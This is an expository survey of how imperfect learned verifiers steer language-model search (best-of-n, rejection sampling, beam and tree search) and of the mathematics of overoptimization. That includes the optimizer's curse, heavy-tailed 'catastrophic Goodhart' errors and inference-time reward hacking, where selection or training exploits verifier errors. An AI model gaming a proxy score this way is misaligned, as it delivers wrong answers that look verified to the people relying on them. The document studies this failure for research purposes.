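# Overoptimization when imperfect learned verifiers direct search

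## How a verifier directs a language model's search

A language model can use extra computation on a problem by writing many candidate solutions instead of one, but something then has to choose among them. The *generator* is the model that proposes the candidates, or the next steps of unfinished ones. The *verifier* is anything that scores, accepts or rejects them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) drew 100 solutions to each grade-school arithmetic test problem from a GPT-3 model, scored them with a second trained model, and returned the one with the top score. With 6-billion-parameter models in both roles, this slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) later treated the two roles as separate ways to use a computation budget,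 since a developer can improve either the candidates or the method of choosing among them.

Most verifiers make mistakes, and a longer search finds more wrong candidates that they score highly. *Overoptimization* means selecting ever more strongly for a high verifier score until the real quality of the results stops improving or falls.

In one problem from the arithmetic dataset of Cobbe and colleagues, a kennel has 3 German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 Bulldogs, which each eat 3. The task is to find how much food the dogs need for a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, so together they need 21 a day, or 147 a week. One model in the paper calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21 and answered 56, counting only one dog of each breed. Another multiplied the number of Bulldogs by the number of days and answered 49. Both wrong solutions are fluent,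 and every multiplication in them is correct.

### What can serve as a verifier

A few verifiers avoid the more serious error, which is accepting a wrong answer. A proof checker tests each inference in a formal proof against the rules of a logic, so a proof that passes is correct. It may still reject a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but then the model usually needs only another attempt, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Most tasks, however, are not stated in a form that a proof checker can read.

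Unit tests, the usual verifier for computer code, run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They catch only the errors that those inputs trigger. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's code also wrongly converted each number to an integer, but it passed because the tests contained only integers.

Developers usually train a verifier for problems written in ordinary language, such as the kennel problem. An *outcome reward model* reads a finished solution and gives a score, typically between 0 and 1, for the chance that it is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, marking a solution correct if its final number matched the answer key, and training a model to predict the mark. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual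 training objective as y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r), where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the score. Training increases this quantity, which moves r toward y. Because the mark depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches 147 through two mistakes that cancel is marked correct, and the verifier learns to score it highly.

A *process reward model* scores the steps of an unfinished solution. Its training objective is the same but summed over the steps, so every step needs a label. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure in which human annotators find the first significant error, and the steps before it count as correct and the later ones as incorrect. This is slow and expensive. Shao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a model that finishes the solution eight times from each step. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any of the eight completions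 reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the fraction that do.

Completions, however, measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether that step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which estimates the likelihood of reaching the right answer. "A Shepherd eats 35 kilograms a week" is true and deserves a high process score. Its value depends on whether the generator goes on to multiply by the number of dogs, and the model that answered 56 did not. A false step can also have a high value, because the generator can ignore it and still reach 147. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that step labels record correctness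 and need not show that a solution is on the right path.

Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers trained on labels from human annotators, from completions, and from a large model asked to check each step. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first wrong step, human labels gave an average F1 score (which balances catching errors against passing sound solutions) of 56.5 from 264,000 samples. The model's labels gave 46.5 and completions 40.1, each from 860,000 samples. When the same verifiers had to pick one of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with accuracies of 64.9 percent for human labels, 65.3 percent for the model's labels and 65.9 percent for completions. The one-point spread is weak evidence, but it suggests that a test on finished answers is a poor guide to how well a verifier will judge steps.

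Developers can also prompt a general model, with no special training, to score or compare candidates. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, report that this often does worse on reasoning benchmarks than a model fine-tuned for the job. Many newer verifiers are language models that are trained to write their verdicts as text. In *ScalePRM* (2025), their output ranges from a bare yes or no on the whole solution to a written rationale before the verdict on each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write step verdicts but rewards only its verdict on the outcome. How good the step verdicts are then depends on how much predicting the outcome requires checking the steps.

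Developers also use verifier scores to train generators. Shao and colleagues did this with a process reward model that was smaller than the ones that ranked finished solutions but built by the same method. The subject here is search with a fixed generator.

### Four ways to search

*Best-of-n* draws n finished solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose four draws on the kennel problem give the answers 147, 56, 49 and 147, and an outcome reward model scores them 0.80, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.60. Best-of-4 returns 56. Snell and colleagues use a weighted version that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. This version returns 147, whose total is 1.40. A majority vote, which ignores the scores, also returns 147.

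A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but best-of-n needs one score per solution, so the step scores must be combined. Zhang and colleagues multiply them, Shao and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues use the last. The choice can change which solution wins. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 beats one with 0.6 on all three steps under the product or the last score, but loses under the minimum.

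*Rejection sampling* draws candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier above accepts any score over 0.75 and the generator first writes the solution that answers 49, the verifier rejects it. The generator tries again, and the solution that answers 56 passes with 0.85. The search ends before the generator writes the solution that answers 147. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish this kind of verification from ranking because the verifier judges each candidate against a fixed standard rather than against other candidates.

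*Step-level beam search* brings the verifier in before any solution is finished. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use, the generator writes K candidate steps, the verifier scores them, the best b survive, and the generator writes K/b continuations of each survivor. The cycle repeats until the survivors are complete. With K = 4 and b = 2, the kennel search might open with these four steps:

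- The Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day.
- The Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day.
- A Shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms a week.
- The dogs eat 5 + 3 = 8 kilograms a day.

Every opening step except the last is a *viable partial solution*, meaning one that can still be completed correctly. If the verifier scores the last two highest, the search permanently drops both daily totals. It can still reach 147 through the weekly figure (3 × 35 + 2 × 21), but only if the generator includes the dogs. If the verifier had kept only the false step, the generator would have had to abandon what it had already written to reach a correct answer. Yu and colleagues test whether a partial solution is viable by completing it several times and checking whether any completion reaches the right answer. A viable partial solution can therefore be judged unviable if the few completions all go wrong.

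A variant called lookahead search tries to improve the verifier's scores before the search uses them. For each candidate step, the generator writes up to k further steps without randomness, and the verifier scores the solution at that point. In the kennel problem, this might show that the weekly figure will come out as 56. Lookahead also requires more generation, so Snell and colleagues count a search with n beams as n × (k + 1) samples.

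*Tree search* is the broader family of methods in which partial solutions form the branches of a tree and scores determine where to extend it. The best-known example, Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly selects a branch that has scored well or has had few visits, extends it, evaluates the result, and updates the estimates for the earlier steps. It can therefore return to "15 kilograms a day" after the weekly branch scores poorly. Snell and colleagues describe lookahead search as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes another form, diverse verifier tree search, which divides the budget among separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each, so that one overrated first step cannot dominate the whole search.

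*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats beam search and best-of-n as two ends of one procedure. They differ in how much the generator writes between calls to the verifier, which is a single step in beam search and a whole solution in best-of-n. The paper explains the appeal of frequent calls with the example of a monkey typing at random. For a six-letter word, checking after every letter takes about 26 tries per letter, or 156 in all, while checking only at the end takes about 309 million. The whole saving depends on the example's assumption that the verifier is never wrong about a letter.

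### Scores, coverage and precision

The *proxy score* is the number a verifier gives. *True quality* is what that score is meant to estimate, and researchers measure it with something the search did not use, such as an answer key, a fuller set of tests or a stronger reference scorer. For example, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of two coding benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites to measure true quality. If they had used the original tests for both, the wrong programs that passed would have counted as successes.

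*Coverage* is the chance that at least one candidate is correct, whether or not the search returns it. If each independent draw on a problem is correct with probability p, coverage after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula overstates average coverage if p is averaged over problems of unequal difficulty. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. Ten draws would give 96 percent coverage if all the problems were equally hard, but actual coverage is 61 percent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

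Iyengar writes the chance of success as coverage, the chance that a correct candidate exists, times the chance that the search selects it, given that it exists. On the same benchmark, coverage rises to 98 percent with enough samples, while majority voting stays near 43 percent.

For verifiers that accept or reject, two measures are easy to confuse. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones accepts 90 of each. Its false positive rate is 10 percent, but half of what it accepts is wrong. On a harder problem with only 10 correct candidates in 1,000, the same verifier accepts 9 correct and 99 wrong, so its precision drops to about 8 percent although its false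 positive rate is still 10 percent. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct candidates accepted, and f is the false positive rate, then precision is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The literature uses similar names for both kinds of error. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) defines "false positive probability" as the chance that an accepted sample is wrong, which is one minus precision. Stroebl and colleagues plot a "false positive rate" that climbs with the number of attempts, while the mathematical model in their appendix holds the chance of accepting a wrong solution constant. The two are consistent because easy tasks yield an accepted solution within a few attempts, and the hard tasks that remain produce few correct candidates, so a larger share of the solutions accepted late in the search are wrong.

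### Final choice and steering

A verifier can do two jobs in a search. It can make the final choice of which finished solution the system returns, and it can *steer*, meaning that its scores determine during generation which partial solutions get more computation. Best-of-n uses the verifier only for the final choice. In rejection sampling, the verifier also determines when sampling stops, so wrongly rejecting a solution leads to another draw. Beam search and tree search use the verifier to steer, and usually to make the final choice as well.

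If the verifier makes an error in the final choice, the system returns a wrong answer, such as 56 when 147 is among the candidates. An error in steering may never show up as a wrong answer, but it spends computation on a poor branch or discards a good one, and an exact checker at the end cannot recover the lost computation or the discarded branch. With an answer key at the end, the kennel beam search would never return 56. But if the verifier had already discarded every viable opening, the search would probably return nothing, or need a fresh start and a larger budget. The damage also depends on the search procedure, since beam search cannot recover a branch it has dropped, but a tree search with backtracking can if the budget lasts.

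Yu and colleagues make this separation measurable. They count a search as successful if any of its finished solutions is correct, so the final choice among them does not affect the result. They attribute a failure to generation if at some step the generator produced no viable partial solution, and to selection if viable ones existed but the verifier dropped them all.

### Overoptimization and diminishing returns

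Best-of-n's success rate levels off as the number of draws grows even with a perfect verifier, so a flattening curve alone does not show that the verifier is making errors. With a perfect verifier, the success rate equals coverage, the probability that at least one draw is correct. If each draw has a 0.2 probability of being correct, coverage is 59 percent after 4 draws, 83 percent after 8 and 97 percent after 16. The second doubling adds less than the first because fewer failures remain, but extra draws never lower the success rate when the verifier is perfect.

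Overoptimization requires verifier error. The clearest sign is a fall in true quality, which Cobbe and colleagues saw when they ranked more than 400 solutions per problem. The best proxy score among the candidates can't be used to detect this fall, because adding candidates never lowers the highest score. The solutions themselves sometimes show signs of overoptimization. Snell and colleagues found that heavy search against their process reward model produced some solutions padded with repetitive, uninformative steps and others only one or two steps long.

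When true quality levels off without falling, it is useful to compare it with coverage. If correct candidates keep appearing but the search keeps failing to return them, selection is limiting quality. When the verifier steers the search, it influences which candidates exist, so the comparison has to be with independent samples from the same generator at a matched budget rather than with the search's own coverage.

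## Mathematical results on picking the highest score

Mathematical results on best-of-n concern how the true quality of the highest-scoring candidate changes as n grows. Most assume independent draws on a single problem and a fixed verifier. Under those assumptions, where the verifier's errors fall matters more than their average size, because at large n the outcome depends on the few candidates with the highest scores.

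### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and attributed it to selection, since an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. In one of their examples, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high, and with thirty such options it is about 2 too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

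Suppose that true quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that the verifier's error is independent of quality and has the same distribution, and that the score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner of best-of-16 has an average score of about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of any score is quality and half is error, so the winner's true quality averages about 1.25.

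With 256 draws, the winner scores about 4.0 and has a true quality of about 2.0. The verifier now overrates it by 2.0 instead of 1.25, but the winner is also better than before. Both the overrating and the true quality keep growing with n. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. True quality here grows at about 0.71 times that rate. The verifier's errors do lower the winner's quality, since a perfect verifier would return a candidate worth 1.77 from 16 draws rather than 1.25, but they never make an extra draw harmful. A growing gap between proxy score and true quality is therefore not enough to show overoptimization.

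Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with prior knowledge about the options. In the normal example, this halves every score. The halved scores are right on average, even for the winner, but the same candidate still wins. The adjustment changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others, because it reduces the less reliable scores more.

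### When extra draws do harm

A small change to the errors produces a decline. Suppose the verifier scores 99 percent of candidates exactly right, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1 percent are worthless, but the verifier gives them the top score. Best-of-n returns a sound candidate only if all n draws are sound, which has probability 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n sound candidates is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Expected quality is therefore

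0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

The expected true value of the selected candidate is 0.50 for a single draw, peaks at about 0.82 for 9 or 10 draws, and falls to 0.36 at 100. With 69 or more draws, the search does worse than returning the first candidate. The best of 100 draws has an expected value of about 0.99, so the decline is not due to a lack of good candidates.

This verifier is excellent by most ordinary measures. It orders 98 percent of candidate pairs correctly, its scores correlate at 0.94 with true quality, and its average squared error is only 0.01. A different verifier could have the same average squared error and barely reduce the quality of the selected candidate. If 4 percent of candidates were worthless and the verifier scored them at 0.5, best-of-100 would still return a candidate with a true quality of about 0.99, because the overrated candidates would almost never have the highest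 score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the difference in a formula. Rank everything the generator might produce by its score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the highest rank among n draws. As n grows, the density concentrates near 1, and at n = 64 about half of the probability lies in the top 1 percent of ranks. The formula depends only on ranks, so stretching or compressing the scores without reordering them does not change the result.

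A defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can change expected quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. It therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 100 in the example. Expected quality peaks earlier, near n = 10, because further draws then add so little quality that even a small risk of selecting from the defective region outweighs the gain.

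Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of quality against n has no more turning points than Q. In the example, Q climbs and then drops, so quality rises and falls once, and a developer who could measure it would be right to stop at the first decline. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the curve for any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too strong as stated, because the curve can turn twice. If the top 0.001 percent of candidates in the example were perfect instead of worthless, expected quality would peak near n = 10, drop to about 0.01 at n = 1,000, and approach 1 by n = 1,000,000.

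### Light and heavy tails

If a verifier's score is true quality plus random error, whether high scores can be trusted depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are *light-tailed*.

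Kwa and colleagues prove theorems about the average quality of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises. Best-of-n with a large n also selects from the highest scores, though it is not quite the same procedure. Both results below assume that the errors in the score are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the threshold grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to that of an unselected candidate. Kwa and colleagues call this second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

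A problem with right and wrong answers shows the mechanism. Let correct candidates have quality 1 and wrong ones quality 0, and let 20 percent be correct. A candidate with score s had an error of s − 1 if it is correct and an error of s if it is wrong. The score favours the first explanation by the ratio of the two errors' probability densities, f(s − 1)/f(s). Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives the chance that the candidate is correct:

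| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 53% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 27% | 21% |

With normal errors the ratio is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit, so a high enough score is nearly conclusive evidence that the answer is correct. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and the ratio stays at e (about 2.7) for every score above 1, so raising the score further adds no evidence. Student's t has power-law tails, so at high scores an error of s is almost as likely as an error of s − 1. The ratio therefore approaches 1, and the chance of a correct answer falls back towards 20 percent.

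Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any bounded quality with independent errors. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n choice approaches the best possible value under normal errors, a level above the average under Laplace errors, and the average under heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed case, if some smaller n does better than a random choice, quality must eventually decline as n increases.

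Quality may not start to decline until the number of draws is far larger than is practical. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found clear declines for Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but with 30 degrees of freedom quality was still rising at 512 draws. Quality eventually returns to the average in both cases, but the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−1/ν), where n is the number of draws and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

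Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two trained reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave text from a chat model scores that looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest ones. This suggests light-tailed errors, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Under the theorem on light-tailed errors, overoptimization should not occur if the errors are also independent of quality, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured it in experiments with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

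### Errors that depend on quality

Even normal errors can stop the improvement if they depend on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the verifier scores every candidate perfectly except those with quality between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is far more likely to come from one of these mediocre candidates with an error of 5 or more than from a candidate with a quality of 6, because candidates that good are extraordinarily rare. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, but it is 1, because the better mediocre candidates need smaller errors to reach a given score. Either way, quality stops growing even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

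Picking the highest score can also do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues consider normally distributed errors whose standard deviation varies with quality and is largest at one quality level. As n grows, the winner's quality approaches that level, whether it is high or low. This happens because, at a high score s, a difference in spread changes the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while a difference in quality changes it only in proportion to s. If the verifier's errors vary most on bad candidates, best-of-n eventually returns bad candidates. In one of their simulations where quality declined this way, the verifier still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

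For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct candidates are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong candidates are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. At small n the higher mean usually wins, and at large n the wider spread does. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c. The wrong candidates catch up at roughly

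n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This formula is very sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and σ_c = 1, n* is about 7 if σ_w is 1.5 and about 270,000 if σ_w is 1.2. A modest error in measuring the spread of the wrong answers' scores could therefore make a search that should stop after a few draws look safe to run for as long as is practical, or the reverse.

Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score existing sets of 10,000 answers to mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance, a combination that leads to a decline in accuracy as the number of candidates, n, grows. Their analysis also helps explain why improvement can be slow. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially in n with a perfect verifier, but only roughly as a power of n with an imperfect verifier and normally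 distributed scores. This is true even when the correct candidates' scores have the larger variance and a correct candidate is eventually selected as n grows.

### How far selection moves from the generator

Researchers often plot true quality against how far selection has shifted the output away from what the generator would normally produce. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the selected outputs, where q is an output's probability under best-of-n and p its probability under the generator. The standard formula for best-of-n is

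log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. It follows from the density of the winner's rank. If every output is distinct and has a negligible probability, the ratio q/p at rank u is n uⁿ⁻¹. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u over the winner's rank is −1/n. The formula gives 1.4 for 10 draws and 3.6 for 100, so the divergence grows slowly even when n grows tenfold.

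Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this widely used expression is an upper bound on the divergence and not generally equal to it. A language model has a finite set of outputs, so each one occupies an interval of ranks. Selection may favour the top of an interval over the bottom, but this adds nothing to the divergence because both ends are the same output. In their simplest example, the generator has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is close to exact for long solutions, each of which is very improbable.

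The formula gives the same value whether the verifier gives its highest scores to the best candidates or the worst, so it measures how strongly the search selects, not whether selection helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small case in which a verifier overrates two rare, poor outputs. As n grows, true reward under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, while the divergence approaches a finite limit because the top-scoring output has a positive probability before selection.

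A small divergence also doesn't guarantee safety when a developer trains a model against the scores. Kwa and colleagues show that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. It only has to produce outputs with enormous scores slightly more often than before, and the true quality of those outputs need not be better than average.

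### Bounds from the verifier's average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much can be guaranteed when only a verifier's average error is known. They define ε² as the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's ordinary outputs. Both score and quality lie between 0 and a maximum R. They compare best-of-n with a better, hypothetical generator and define the loss as that generator's average true quality minus best-of-n's.

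The second ingredient is the *coverage coefficient* C. It is the ratio of an output's probability under the better generator to its probability under the actual generator, averaged over the better generator's outputs. A large C means that good answers are hard to find by sampling. For example, if the actual generator is correct 20 percent of the time, a better generator could give only correct answers, in the same proportions as the actual one. Each correct answer would then be five times as likely, and C would be 5. "Coverage" can also mean the chance that some candidate is correct, which is a different quantity.

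Once n is large enough relative to C, the loss of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

The first term is the loss from searching too little. It shrinks as 1/n because more draws make it more likely that the candidates include one as good as the better generator would produce. The second term is the loss from relying on the scores, and it grows with n.

The second term grows because best-of-n can make some outputs more likely than they were under the generator. The increase is at most a factor of n, since the returned output must be one of the n draws. In the worst case, all of that increase goes to candidates with large errors. The winner's average squared error is then n times ε², and its average error can be as large as √n times ε.

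In the example with 1 percent worthless candidates, ε² is 0.01, so the second term is 0.32 at n = 10 and 1.0 at n = 100. The verifier overrates the winner by an average of 0.10 and 0.63, respectively. In the normal example, the same inequality holds for the winner's average error. There ε² is 1, so the term is 16 at n = 256, but the verifier overrates the winner by only 2.0. The bound is fairly close when the errors are concentrated in a few top-scoring candidates and very loose when they are spread out.

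It also shows why a small average error gives little protection at large n. To keep the second term below 0.1 at n = 10,000, ε² must be at most one in a million. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a fault that affects one candidate in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the average squared error, which is hard to notice in tests on ordinary outputs. But best-of-10,000 has a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one such candidate, and will select it if the verifier gives it the top score.

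Balancing the two terms gives a number of draws n proportional to ε^(−2/3) and a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the verifier's typical error. If the typical error falls to one eighth of its original value, n rises about fourfold and the loss falls to about a quarter.

Huang and colleagues prove that a better analysis could not remove the term that grows with n. For example, suppose nearly all candidates have quality a and accurate scores, but one in n is worthless and scores slightly higher. The average squared error is about a²/n, so with a verifier whose average squared error is ε², a can be as large as about √(n · ε²). Best-of-n draws at least one worthless candidate at least 63 percent of the time, and then picks it for its higher score and loses a. They also show that for every n, there is some problem on which best-of-n loses an amount of order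 ε^(2/3).

Other selection algorithms that use the same scores can do better than best-of-n, but for any such algorithm, there is some combination of verifier and problem on which it loses at least ¼√(C · ε²). This is because the algorithm has access only to scores, not true quality, so it behaves the same way on two problems with identical scores, even if the top-scoring answers are good in one and bad in the other. This lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε, while best-of-n's worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.001, the bound is on the order of 0.001 and best-of-n's worst-case loss is on the order of 0.01. Huang and colleagues construct a more pessimistic selection rule that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

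Best-of-n comes close to the limit by itself if no answer is much more likely under the better generator than under the actual one. Problems with right and wrong answers meet this condition when the generator is correct reasonably often. In the case above, every correct answer is exactly five times as likely under the better generator, so the first term shrinks exponentially in n. The recommended n is about 5 × log(1/ε), or 12 if ε is 0.1, up to an unknown constant factor.

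Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether average quality is the right measure for tasks such as dialogue. Developers usually train and evaluate reward models for these tasks on comparisons between two responses, so a numerical true quality may not exist. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, which is how often the selected response beats an ordinary one, and measure the verifier's error by how often it misjudges a pair. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor. This result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, whose hard cases depend on a few outputs with exceptionally high rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. The two analyses also agree that excessive search is risky, since the error term in Sriraman and Block's bound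 grows in proportion to n.

### What the theorems leave open

Huang and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that harmful combinations of generator and verifier exist, but the bounds do not show that a given reward model is part of one. They also note that average squared error may be too crude a measure, which would make their bounds conservative. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of answers from several tasks and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. Those sets had only 32 answers per problem, so they could not reveal a decline that begins at 100 answers.

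A developer also can't use the bounds to decide when to stop, because they leave out constant factors and the best n depends on C and ε for the particular problem. Estimating either requires knowing which answers are good, which is what the search was meant to find out. An average over many problems is a poor substitute, because an n that suits a hard problem may be well above the best n for an easy one.

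The top of the ranking is even harder to measure. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of candidates can establish that quality will keep rising when the search draws more candidates than the set contains. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 random candidates by hand and finds none that is both bad and highly scored. That result is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of 0.3 percent for such candidates, and best-of-1,000 would then draw at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

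## Mathematical results on wrong answers that pass

When every answer is either right or wrong and the verifier only accepts or rejects, an exact formula can replace the bounds. It shows that rejecting correct answers mostly makes the search longer, while accepting wrong ones limits how often the search can ever succeed.

### The success formula

Suppose the generator draws n candidates independently and the search returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the search returns nothing and fails. Let a be the chance that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, right or wrong. In the notation used earlier for precision, a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p).

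Iyengar derives the chance of success by putting the candidates in a random order. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates is then equivalent to taking the first accepted one, so the result also applies to rejection sampling that gives up after n tries. The search succeeds at candidate k if the verifier rejects the k − 1 candidates before it, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹, and then accepts a correct one, which has probability a. Adding these chances for every k from 1 to n gives a geometric series, whose sum is

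(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is its precision.

Suppose 20 percent of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Then a is 0.18 and s is 0.26.

| Draws | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
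| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.31 | under 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At every budget, 69 percent of the returned answers are correct, or nine for every four wrong ones. Extra draws replace empty results with answers but don't change this ratio. The success rate therefore levels off at the precision of 0.69, even though the candidates almost always include a correct one by then. On any single problem, the success rate never falls as the budget grows, whereas with best-of-n it does in some of the earlier examples.

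### Two kinds of error

The ceiling is easiest to analyse as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) × t/f,

or 1/4 × 9 = 9/4 in the example.

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the ceiling on the success rate is 1 however many correct answers it rejects, and false rejections only increase the number of draws needed. A verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers reaches 98 percent success after 20 draws, and one that accepts 45 percent needs 42 draws to reach the same rate. The exception is a problem on which the verifier rejects every correct answer. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but are unsure whether it arises in practice.

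Once the verifier accepts some wrong answers, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on t/f. Halving t in the example lowers it from 0.69 to 0.53. Fixing false rejections would still help much less than fixing false acceptances. Accepting every correct answer would raise the ceiling only to 0.71, while rejecting every wrong answer would raise it to 1. To reach a ceiling of 0.99 with t unchanged, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 440 wrong answers.

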